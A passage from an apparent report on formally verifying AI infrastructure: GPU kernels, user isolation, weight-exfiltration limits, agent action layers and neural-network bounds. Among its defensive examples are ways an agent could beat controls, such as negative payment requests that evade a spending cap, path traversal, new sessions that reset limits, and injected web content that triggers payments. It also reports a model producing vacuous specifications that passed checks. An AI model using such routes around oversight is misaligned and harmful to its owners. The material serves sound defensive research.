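  y = 1
```

If thread 0 follows the written order, it can't reach the undefined operation. Only thread 1 can set x to 1, and it does so only after thread 0 has tested x and set y to 1. But the compiler may move `y = 1` to the top of thread 0. Thread 1 can then copy the 1 into x before thread 0 tests x.

Verifying the final machine code would avoid this problem, since the compiler has already done its reordering, but NVIDIA doesn't fully document that code. The University of Rochester's ROCetta Project has published formal definitions of the machine code for Pascal, a generation of chips from 2016, and of parts of the code for two other generations.

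### Verifying production kernels

Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK have verified kernels that AI companies could use as they are. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes a tool that compiles a kernel's unmodified source code to PTX and compares the result with a mathematical specification. The tool tries to prove that the kernel has no data races, finishes, produces output that is correct within a tolerance, and leaves all other memory unchanged.

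TensorLean first works out which operations must happen before others and uses this order to rule out races. The kernel's final memory is then the same for every schedule, so the tool can analyse the kernel much like a sequential program. For loops that build up a result piece by piece, as in FlashAttention, TensorLean has a ready-made form of invariant and needs only one query to an automatic solver. This form plays the same role as Astrée's ellipses for digital filters.

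The researchers ran TensorLean on 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in the second, third and fourth versions of FlashAttention. It proved 83 correct, and the other 66 led the researchers to 38 bugs. One was a data race in FlashAttention-4 that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs. Of the 102 FlashAttention instances, TensorLean proved 56 correct, and each of the other 46 failed because of a bug in the source code. So, at least on the FlashAttention kernels, TensorLean seems to have avoided the false alarms that make sound tools laborious to use.

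TensorLean also handles rounding better than a model based only on real numbers. It proves that the kernel's algebra matches the specification exactly, then calculates a separate bound on the rounding error. The user still has to decide how much error is acceptable. Thirteen of the bugs were numerical.

### Model compilers

A model compiler turns a description of a network, usually written in a framework such as PyTorch, into kernels for a particular chip. It might merge two operations or change how an array is laid out in memory. Each change should preserve the function the network computes.

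GPU compilers have bugs. When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler. His group later tested compilers for OpenCL, a language for GPU programs, by feeding them random programs. They found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products.

Proving a whole compiler correct, as Leroy did with CompCert, makes sense if the compiler changes slowly, but if it changes every few weeks, checking each program it produces is easier. Volta can compare a compiler's optimised kernel with a reference, and TensorLean analyses PTX after compilation, so a mistake at an earlier stage should make the proof fail. Two of TensorLean's 38 bugs were compiler errors. Neither approach covers ptxas, which translates the PTX afterwards.

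Researchers also need a precise description of the original network. Koska and colleagues suggest taking it from TorchLean, a framework that can import PyTorch networks into Lean, so that people wouldn't have to review a handwritten specification. But TorchLean's proofs don't cover everything it runs. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* explains that its GPU code relies on NVIDIA's libraries for operations such as matrix multiplication, and developers test this code with NVIDIA's error-checking tools.

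### Isolation between users

Two customers' requests often share a GPU, and Donaldson warns that a failure to keep them apart could be very serious. We can state the property precisely. Let out(a, b) be what Alice receives when she sends a and Bob sends b. Alice's answers are isolated from Bob's requests if

out(a, b) = out(a, b′)

for every a, b and b′. In other words, nothing Bob sends can make a difference to Alice.

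A fast inference engine may violate this property even when it has no bugs. Bob's request can change the size of the batch that includes Alice's request, which can change the order of additions and so the last digits of her result. If the two share a prefix cache, Alice may also get a faster reply when Bob has recently sent the same text, and she could learn something about his request from the delay. An engineer can give each customer a separate cache and use reproducible operators, which slows the engine, or prove a weaker property that ignores timing and rounding.

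Isolation also depends on the operating system and the chip. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Theorem and Anthropic proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on xv6, a small teaching operating system. Using xv6 made the task much smaller, but commercial services use far larger systems.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) examines NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator. It limits its analysis to the module where configuration requests enter the chip, because unauthorised requests can be caught there before they take effect. The analysis doesn't cover leaks elsewhere in the chip.

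### Protecting the weights

An attacker who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of its owner's safeguards. Ideally, we would prove that the weights can never leave the data centre. But the model's answers have to leave, and an attacker inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in them.

A limit on the amount of outgoing data is much easier to prove. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and the facility allows at most 100 kilobytes of text out per second. Stealing all the weights through that channel would take about four months. The code that counts outgoing bytes can be short enough to verify, and the limit holds whatever the model writes, provided that no other channel leads out.

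RAND extends this idea to a whole facility in its design for secure inference data centers, which aims to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The design includes only the features that the facility needs, keeps its software fixed, and restricts its connections and physical access. Each restriction leaves engineers less to verify. With fixed software, for example, they can verify one version instead of a stream of updates. Where a data diode blocks traffic in one direction, they don't have to consider messages from that direction. RAND proposes to formally verify the protocols that the remaining parts of the system use to communicate.

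The restrictions also make the facility less useful to most AI companies, which update their software constantly and connect their models to the internet. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says organizations could build such centers with proven technology, and urges them to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

Confidential computing is easier to add to an ordinary data center, which may help explain why experts ranked it higher. The chip runs the model inside a protected area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. But Yao and colleagues point out that users have to trust the chip maker's internal code, and that secrets can leak through side channels such as timing.

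### How well the conditions from flight software carry over

Unlike Airbus's code, which kept the same patterns for years, GPU code keeps changing. When Donaldson's group began GPUVerify in 2011, almost all kernels used only barriers to synchronise their threads. GPUVerify depended on this, because a race-free kernel of that kind behaves the same way under every schedule. Modern kernels also use background copies with their own signals, as the Hopper example does, so they are no longer the kind GPUVerify was designed for. Koska and colleagues' model also needs extending already, because it lacks the matrix instructions of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

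Critics of verification have long argued that its greatest weakness is handling change. Donaldson recalls a 1979 argument by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that someone might spend years verifying an important program if it stayed the same, but real programs are constantly modified. Even with automated tools, Amazon Web Services found that small, apparently unrelated edits could stop a verifier from accepting code it had accepted before.

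Donaldson thinks the argument will be much weaker if AI can keep proofs up to date. That seems especially plausible for kernels, because their mathematics changes much more slowly than their code. The formula for attention can stay the same from one version of FlashAttention to the next, and TensorLean keeps this formula separate from memory layout. It has about 10,000 lines of specifications for 151,000 lines of kernel code. If people can reuse most of a specification, they can leave a machine to redo the proofs for each new chip.

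Almost everyone also agrees on what to verify for kernels, as they did for flight software. The fast version of a kernel should match the simple one. An inference engine has a clear specification too, but its developers keep adding shortcuts that affect memory, scheduling and several users at once. Each new shortcut may require a new invariant, much as new features in seL4 required extensive repairs to its proof.

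Researchers who verify GPU code have less access than Astrée's developers, who worked closely with Airbus. They can read many of the kernels, but they have to rely on NVIDIA's compiler, ptxas, and on machine code that NVIDIA only partly documents. NVIDIA could do much more than outside researchers to close this gap, by publishing a complete definition of the machine code or by verifying ptxas.

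## Verifying the layer that carries out a model's actions

Even if every kernel is correct and the weights never leave the data centre, a model may still output requests for harmful actions, such as a payment to a fraudster prompted by a malicious web page, or the deletion of the wrong folder. Nobody can prove that a large model will never output such requests. Moon and Varshney therefore prove that the code receiving the requests produces only effects that a stated policy allows, whatever the model outputs.

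They compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the operators lose control. The rods work without anyone having to predict how the reactor will fail. Similarly, the proof assumes nothing about the model's weights, training or goals, and treats the model as a box that may return any request.

### A spending limit

Suppose an agent can make payments in whole dollars, and its owner wants it to spend no more than $100 in total. The action layer could run this loop.

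```
spent = 0
loop forever:
    amount = next request from the model
    if spent + amount <= 100:
        pay(amount)
        spent = spent + amount
```

To verify the loop, we let `amount` be any whole number on every pass. Verification researchers call this *havoc*, and it means the proof can rely only on the value's type. The proof therefore holds whether the model's amounts are correct, mistaken or chosen to steal the money, because in every case they are a sequence of whole numbers.

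Let `paid` be the amount of money that has actually left the account. We want to prove that it never exceeds 100. The loop doesn't check `paid` directly, so we need an invariant that connects it to `spent`:

paid ≤ spent ≤ 100

`spent` and `paid` both start at 0, so the invariant holds at the beginning. Suppose it holds before some request. If the test fails, the layer does nothing and the invariant still holds. If the test succeeds, `spent` goes up by `amount`, and the test ensures that the new total is at most 100. As long as `pay` never sends more than the amount requested, `paid` goes up by no more than `spent` does. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of requests.

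This argument holds only if `amount` is never negative. A model could request −900 and then 1,000. The first request lowers `spent` to −900 but leaves `paid` unchanged, because money that has left the account doesn't come back. The second raises `spent` to exactly 100, which the test allows, so the layer pays out $1,000. The layer therefore has to check that `amount` ≥ 0.

The mistake is easy to miss because `spent` stays within the limit throughout the attack. An engineer who tried to prove only that `spent ≤ 100` would get a valid machine-checked proof even though the program is faulty.

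Another option is to declare `amount` as a natural number, so that its type rules out negative values. Other code must then parse the model's text into that type and reject "−900". In Moon and Varshney's design, this parsing code belongs to the trusted base, and the proof assumes that it supplies only valid actions.

The proof also assumes that the layer finishes one request before it starts the next. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) shows how a spending cap can fail when requests overlap. Dogwood is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules about sequences of agent actions. Suppose three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. Privy, which provides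 digital wallets to software developers, warns that its spending caps have the same problem. Its running totals change only after a wallet has signed a transaction, so simultaneous requests may all pass.

Even a correct spending total may cover less than the owner expects. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the service keeps a separate history for each session and that the calling software chooses the session's ID. If an agent could start new sessions, it could spend the full limit in each one.

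The limit also does not determine who gets the money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. If the user also has a colleague called Bob, the agent may pay the colleague instead. The theorem still holds because the payment is within the limit.

Additional rules can make this less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member. A rule from AWS allows a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. This stops the agent from making up an account number, but the agent could still look up the wrong Bob.

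### The general theorem

A real action layer stores much more than a single total, so proving its safety directly can be difficult. Moon and Varshney describe the layer in two ways. The *abstract machine* is simple enough that its safety is easy to prove. The *concrete machine* includes the details of the working software. They then prove that the concrete machine never does anything the abstract machine couldn't do.

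Each machine starts in some state s, receives an action a from the model, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. An event is an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. When the layer rejects an action, the event is that nothing happens. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines which steps are acceptable. For the spending limit, Π allows a payment only if its amount isn't negative and the new total is at most 100.

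For example, the abstract machine might store only the total, 75, while the concrete machine stores a list of payments, [30, 45]. We call their states *related* when the total equals the sum of the list. If both machines record a payment of 20, the total becomes 95 and the list becomes [30, 45, 20], so the states are still related.

Write s and e for the abstract machine's states and events, and t and f for the concrete machine's. The proof needs three conditions.

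- R1: The two starting states are related.
- R2: Suppose s and t are related, and the concrete machine can respond to action a with event f and move to t′. Then the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching event e and move to a state s′ that is related to t′.
- R3: If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

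It also needs a proof that the abstract machine satisfies its policy at every step of every possible sequence of actions. The theorem is that the concrete machine then satisfies its own policy at every step, however the model chooses its actions.

To prove this, we consider any model and any run of the concrete machine that the model could cause. By R1, the two machines start in related states. Applying R2 to each step in turn gives a run of the abstract machine with the same actions. We already know the abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, so it is safe for this one. By R3, the concrete machine is therefore also safe at each step.

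The proof holds however intelligent the model is, because it covers every sequence of actions the model could choose. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the layer is useful. If the abstract machine is allowed to refuse any request, a concrete machine that refuses everything satisfies all three conditions.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a roughly 100-line framework for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph whose nodes do jobs such as reading a file or calling a tool. After each node runs, the framework follows the edge whose label matches the chosen action.

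The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the model as a method with no body. The method is specified only to return a value of type `Action`, which has four variants, so the proof has to work for every value of that type. The policy allows the agent to read files only within a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

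The file rule requires every path to start with the path of the chosen folder. If the folder is `/work`, the path `/work/../secrets` meets this requirement but leads outside the folder. The layer therefore has to convert each path to its standard form before applying the rule.

Moon and Varshney used Dafny to translate their verified code into the Python program that runs. The theorem applies to the state machine in Dafny, so users have to trust the translation. To test it, Moon and Varshney gave the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

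### When the specification checks nothing

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two PocketFlow agents, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny needed at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's graph. Making sure that the specifications were meaningful was harder, because a model that writes both the property and the proof could choose a property that merely describes the code, such as "the layer pays whenever its test succeeds".

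To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They then put each specification through three checks. First, Dafny had to read it and confirm that its types were consistent. Second, verification had to fail after they removed almost all of the invariant and emptied the proofs, because a specification that still passed would demand almost nothing of the code. Third, verification had to fail after a model inserted a plausible mistake into the proof file.

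One empty specification, for an agent that may read only documents on an approved list, passed all three checks. The template for the safety property had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When the model had no access to the code, it treated each document as a tool call and proved that every document was on the approved list.

In a comparison run, the model had access to the code. It correctly didn't count documents as tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. An empty list always satisfies the rule "every tool call in the list is approved", whatever the agent reads. The checks missed this because they tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a check that each rule applies to something in at least one possible run.

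### Effects that bypass the layer

Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect goes through the layer, which they call *effect exclusivity*. This assumption fails if, for example, a tool's code can open a network connection directly, because the layer then cannot refuse the connection. AWS's commercial service has a similar limit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the service controls all the tool requests that pass through its gateway. If a company gives an agent another way to reach a tool, the service does not control requests sent that way.

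Operating systems can block many such routes by confining the agent to a sandbox, but ordinary sandboxes don't come with a proof that they work. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give a program more privileges than it should have. It went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

Moon and Varshney emphasise that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, which is true for requests that go through the layer. But a more capable model may be better at finding a flaw in the software underneath, so the guarantee's assumption of effect exclusivity can become less reliable.

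An approved tool can also be too powerful. Suppose the list includes a shell, which runs any command the agent types. The theorem still guarantees that the agent uses only approved tools, but the agent can now use the shell to delete files or send data. The guarantee rules out much more when the tools are narrow, such as "read the file with this name". But developers then have to anticipate what the agent will need, and an agent that writes software often needs something close to a shell.

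### What related designs prove

In the payment loop, the rule and the code that enforces it are in the same program. Companies with many rules often prefer to write them in a separate policy language, so that security staff can read and change them. Cedar is one such language. Its policies permit or forbid actions for certain users and resources under stated conditions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that checks each of an agent's tool requests against Cedar policies.

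*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes a Lean model of Cedar with about 1,700 lines. The developers proved seven properties of the model, including that a request always fails if any policy forbids it and that the order of the policies never affects the decision. AWS runs a separate Rust program with about 15,700 lines. The developers judged that tools for verifying Rust weren't ready, so they tested the program by sending millions of random inputs to both versions and comparing the results. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing uncovered 21 more.

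Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. These restrictions let a tool translate policies into logical formulas and answer questions about every possible request. AWS gives the example of a rule that refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator changes it to refuse them only when the order is for more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 items that used to fail will now succeed. The tool reports that the new policy permits more than the old one.

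Torlak (2026) proved in *SymCert* that five such analyses miss no problems and raise no false alarms, assuming the automatic solver they rely on is correct. Modelling all five and proving these properties took one working day. A tool built from the verified models was tested on eight example applications. It took less than 60 milliseconds per question and found possible mistakes in three of them.

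The same restrictions prevent Cedar from enforcing our spending limit by itself, because it can't add up earlier payments. Dogwood can, but InfoQ reports that rules about an agent's history can't use Cedar's analysis tools. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. *LEANGUARD* (2026) recovers part of the lost guarantee. Its policies are written in Lean and can refer to earlier events, and its developers proved that their procedure for applying the policies is correct. When the procedure refuses a request, Lean can also search for a similar request and prove that the policy allows it.

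A correct decision also requires correct facts. In AWS's discount example, the customer's membership level comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the size of the order. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so a model can't get a payment approved by claiming that the user has confirmed it.

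*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) is weaker in this respect. It uses a language model to turn a safety request into policy code and formal conditions, and an automatic verifier then proves that the code meets the conditions. But when the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's data and fills in the values that the code checks. If an attacker tricks this model into reporting the wrong recipient, the code will approve the wrong payment even though it meets its conditions. Miculicich and colleagues also warn that users need to check the generated conditions themselves.

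CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks where data came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The model writes a short program that finds the email, reads the account number and makes the payment. CaMeL records that the account number came from an email, so a policy can block the payment unless the user approves it. CaMeL makes these checks while the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the programs are written in a subset of Python that is too flexible to allow strong guarantees, before a program runs, about where information can go, and it proposes a more restricted language.

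Wang and colleagues give the rules in their AgentSpec system a precise meaning but do not prove that its software applies them correctly. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Some conditions are approximate. For example, a rule meant to stop an agent from deleting files can search its Python code for a call to the `rm` command, but the agent could still delete a file with Python's `os.remove` function.

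| Design | What its developers prove | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow layer | Only permitted events, for every sequence of actions | The policy, the parser, Dafny and effect exclusivity |
| Cedar | Seven properties of a Lean model | The Rust program, which the developers tested against the model |
| SymCert | Five policy analyses are correct | The automatic solver |
| LEANGUARD | The procedure for applying policies is correct | The policies |
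| VeriGuard | Generated code meets generated conditions | The conditions and the model that fills in the values |
| CaMeL | No strong guarantee in advance about information flow | The policies and the checks at run time |
| AgentSpec | No proof | The rules and the software that applies them |

### The cost in completed tasks

A layer that blocks harmful actions may also block useful ones. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robot arm. The agent carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories without AgentSpec's rules, and in none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds, compared with about ten seconds for a typical task.

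People wrote these rules. When a language model wrote them instead, they were sometimes too strict. For example, when asked to prevent dangerous spills, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on agents under attacks such as malicious instructions in the data the agents read. The table shows the average share of tasks that the agents completed.

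| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| Attack, no defence | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| Attack, a language model judges each action | 68.3% | 51.5% |
| Attack, VeriGuard | 85.1% | 67.3% |

No attack succeeded against VeriGuard, whereas about half succeeded when the agents had no defence. However, the language model that judged each action also stopped every attack. In a separate experiment that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before formal verification was added. The results show that VeriGuard is a good filter, but not how much the proofs contributed.

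The layer's response to a violation can matter more than how it detects one. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed no tasks when VeriGuard ended the whole task after detecting a violation. Blocking only the suspicious tool call raised the completion rate to 44.6%. Explaining the violation and letting the agent make a new plan raised it to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded. Combining these last two responses raised the completion rate to 63.3%, and no attacks succeeded.

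### Which properties fit the method

Moon and Varshney's method works for any property that the layer can check from the requested action, its details and the layer's own records, such as limits on spending, file access and network destinations. An agent can still cause harm while obeying any of these limits. For example, it can send a secret to an approved address or misuse what it reads in the one folder it may open.

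Physical actions are harder to verify because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *Safe-SDL* (2026) discusses laboratories in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. Heating a flask to 80 °C may be harmless with one mixture and cause an explosion with another. A layer can enforce limits on temperature, pressure and combinations of chemicals, but the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the equipment and on accurate sensors.

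Truthfulness and manipulation are not suited to verification at this layer. Suppose a customer-service agent writes, "Your refund will arrive on Friday." To check this, the layer would have to understand the sentence and know when the refund will arrive. Manipulation is even harder to define, since an agent can pressure someone into a bad purchase using only true statements.

Developers can sometimes make a statement checkable by restricting its form. For example, the model could choose from a set of fixed sentences, and the layer could fill in the refund date from the company's database. The date would be as reliable as the database, but the agent could answer only questions that someone had written a sentence for.

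## Proving bounds on small neural networks

Some action layers use a small neural network for part of a decision, such as judging whether a request looks suspicious. Nobody can read the rules for this judgement from the network's weights, but the network's arithmetic is completely defined, so we can apply abstract interpretation to it much as Astrée does to C code.

A typical small network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0:

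ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Training chooses the weights and constants. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the usual property of a network f as

x ∈ D ⟹ f(x) ∈ S

In words, for every input in the region D, the output lies in the set S. For an aircraft controller, D might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close on the left, and S might contain every output that doesn't advise a left turn.

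For image classifiers, researchers mostly study *local robustness*. Here D contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value, and S contains the outputs that give the photograph's class the highest score. To prove robustness, it is enough to show that this class's score minus each other class's score stays above 0 throughout D.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

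*Bound propagation* starts with limits on the inputs and computes guaranteed limits on the output of each layer in turn. Consider this network, whose input x lies between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network computes the absolute value of x, so its largest output is 1. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Intervals are the simplest bounds to propagate. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLUs give a result in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The analysis therefore can't rule out that y exceeds 1.5, although it never does, because the intervals don't record that x and −x can't both be positive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that this *dependency problem* can make intervals greatly overestimate the output of a complicated function. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the previous layer.

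*Linear relaxation* keeps the connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph never rises above it. In our example l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper bound is ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both neurons gives

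y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

This is the true maximum. The method finds it because the bounds stay formulas in x until the end, so the two x terms cancel.

The lower bound depends on which slopes we choose. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, we get only y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel again and we get y ≥ 0, which is exact. A large network has thousands of such slopes, and the verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good ones with gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks.

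Splitting the problem at x = 0 also removes the false alarm. When x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns 0, so plain intervals are enough to prove that y is at most 1. The other half works the same way. *Branch-and-bound* tools automate this. They compute bounds for the whole region, split it where the bounds are too loose, and repeat this on each part until they have proved the property everywhere, found a real counterexample or run out of time. They can split the range of an input, as we did, or split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative.

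Once a tool has fixed the sign of every neuron's sum, each ReLU is a straight line and the bounds can be exact. Branch-and-bound can therefore be *complete*. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues contrast complete methods with *incomplete* ones, which scale better but raise false alarms. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a sound and complete verifier here, because a network without loops always runs for the same number of steps. The obstacle is time, since a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰.

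### Why the worst cases are hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites the Reluplex work for the result that verifying even simple properties of such networks is an NP-complete problem. We can translate a huge range of other problems, including many puzzles in logic and scheduling, into any NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the case's size.

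The translation from logic is short enough to show. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a puzzle includes the condition "a or b or not c". A single neuron can test it:

ReLU(c − a − b)

This term is 1 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only case in which the condition fails, and 0 otherwise. If a network adds up one such term for each condition, the total is 0 exactly when the input solves the puzzle. The network must also rule out fractions such as a = ½, which it can do by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given network of this kind ever reaches 0 could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

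This result is about the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. An annual competition for these tools includes 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all 100 networks.

### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

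The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu became the field's standard test case. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, to advise an aircraft on how to turn. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and produces a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties of these networks. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

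ACAS Xu suits verification because its inputs have physical meanings. An engineer can define a region such as "the other aircraft is far away and slower than ours" with a few inequalities, and a proof then covers every situation in that region. Proofs about image networks usually cover only small changes to particular photographs, because nobody can define "all images that contain a pedestrian" by limits on pixel values.

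### The limits in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same kinds of rented computer, with at most one graphics processor. A problem counts as settled if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The main track had 3,373 problems in 2026, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. The table shows its results on a selection of networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem | Settled |
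|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | About 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Up to 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
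| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the values the network computes hardly vary. The image transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but contain multiplications and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. To make verification tractable, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one.

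For the transformers and the 100-class networks, the designers left out images that a simple linear relaxation could already verify, so the table understates how often the tools succeed on ordinary images. The tools settled 36 traffic-sign problems, but only by finding counterexamples. None proved a traffic-sign classifier robust around any image. These networks round most of their weights to −1 or 1, which saves memory but makes the output change in sudden jumps.

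The tools also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, which cancels 15 correct ones. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, which came last. These totals combine failures of soundness, where a tool wrongly declares a property proved, with violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made it produce invalid counterexamples.

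Some soundness errors may have gone unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. This could be a real advance, but the competition had little chance of catching a false proof because the designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave seven incorrect results on another set of 72 problems. To expose such errors, one group of researchers contributes networks with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them.

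AI-written tools make this issue more pressing. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, using the coding agent Claude Code. It came second in the main track, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. Its users, however, have to trust a large program that an AI model wrote. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A mistake in the tool would then be harmless, as it is when a language model writes a proof in Lean or Rocq.

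### Training a network to be easy to bound

Unlike Astrée's designers, an engineer who trains a network can choose one that is easy to verify. Two networks may compute the same function and still differ greatly in how well a tool can bound them. For x between 0 and 1,

ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

is always 1, but intervals allow anything from 0 to 2. A network that ignored x and output the constant 1 would give the same answers, and intervals would be exact.

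*Certified training* uses this freedom. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on known examples. At each step, certified training also propagates bounds through the network, calculates the largest loss those bounds allow anywhere in the region around an example, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This trains the network both to give the right answers and to have weights for which the bounds are tight.

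Kaulen and colleagues note that the best current methods train with plain intervals, even though other bounds are more precise. Many of them combine two kinds of loss:

α · (loss allowed by the bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on the worst example found by an attack)

The bounds usually overestimate the worst-case loss, while an attack usually underestimates it because it may miss the worst input. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses. After training, researchers use a more precise branch-and-bound tool to count the test images on which they can prove the network robust.

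This restriction greatly reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with one of the best methods. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the second column shows how far each may change.

| Images | Allowed change | Correct on the original images | Proved correct for every allowed change |
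|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. To get guarantees against a change of 8, which people barely notice, an engineer has to accept a network that misclassifies more than four images in ten and whose guarantee covers only about one image in three.

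The wider network is more accurate than the standard one, but researchers could prove fewer of its answers robust. Some of the unproven answers may still be robust, because for 14.3% of the images, α,β-CROWN ran for 1,000 seconds without reaching a conclusion. The true share of answers that are both correct and robust could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

Better methods may ease the tradeoff between accuracy and provable robustness, but progress has been slower than published results suggest. Most researchers had compared methods at only one balance between the two. Kaulen and colleagues automatically tuned each method across the whole range and found that many earlier results came from poorly tuned versions. When every method was properly tuned, the advances of recent years looked much smaller, especially for larger changes to the image.

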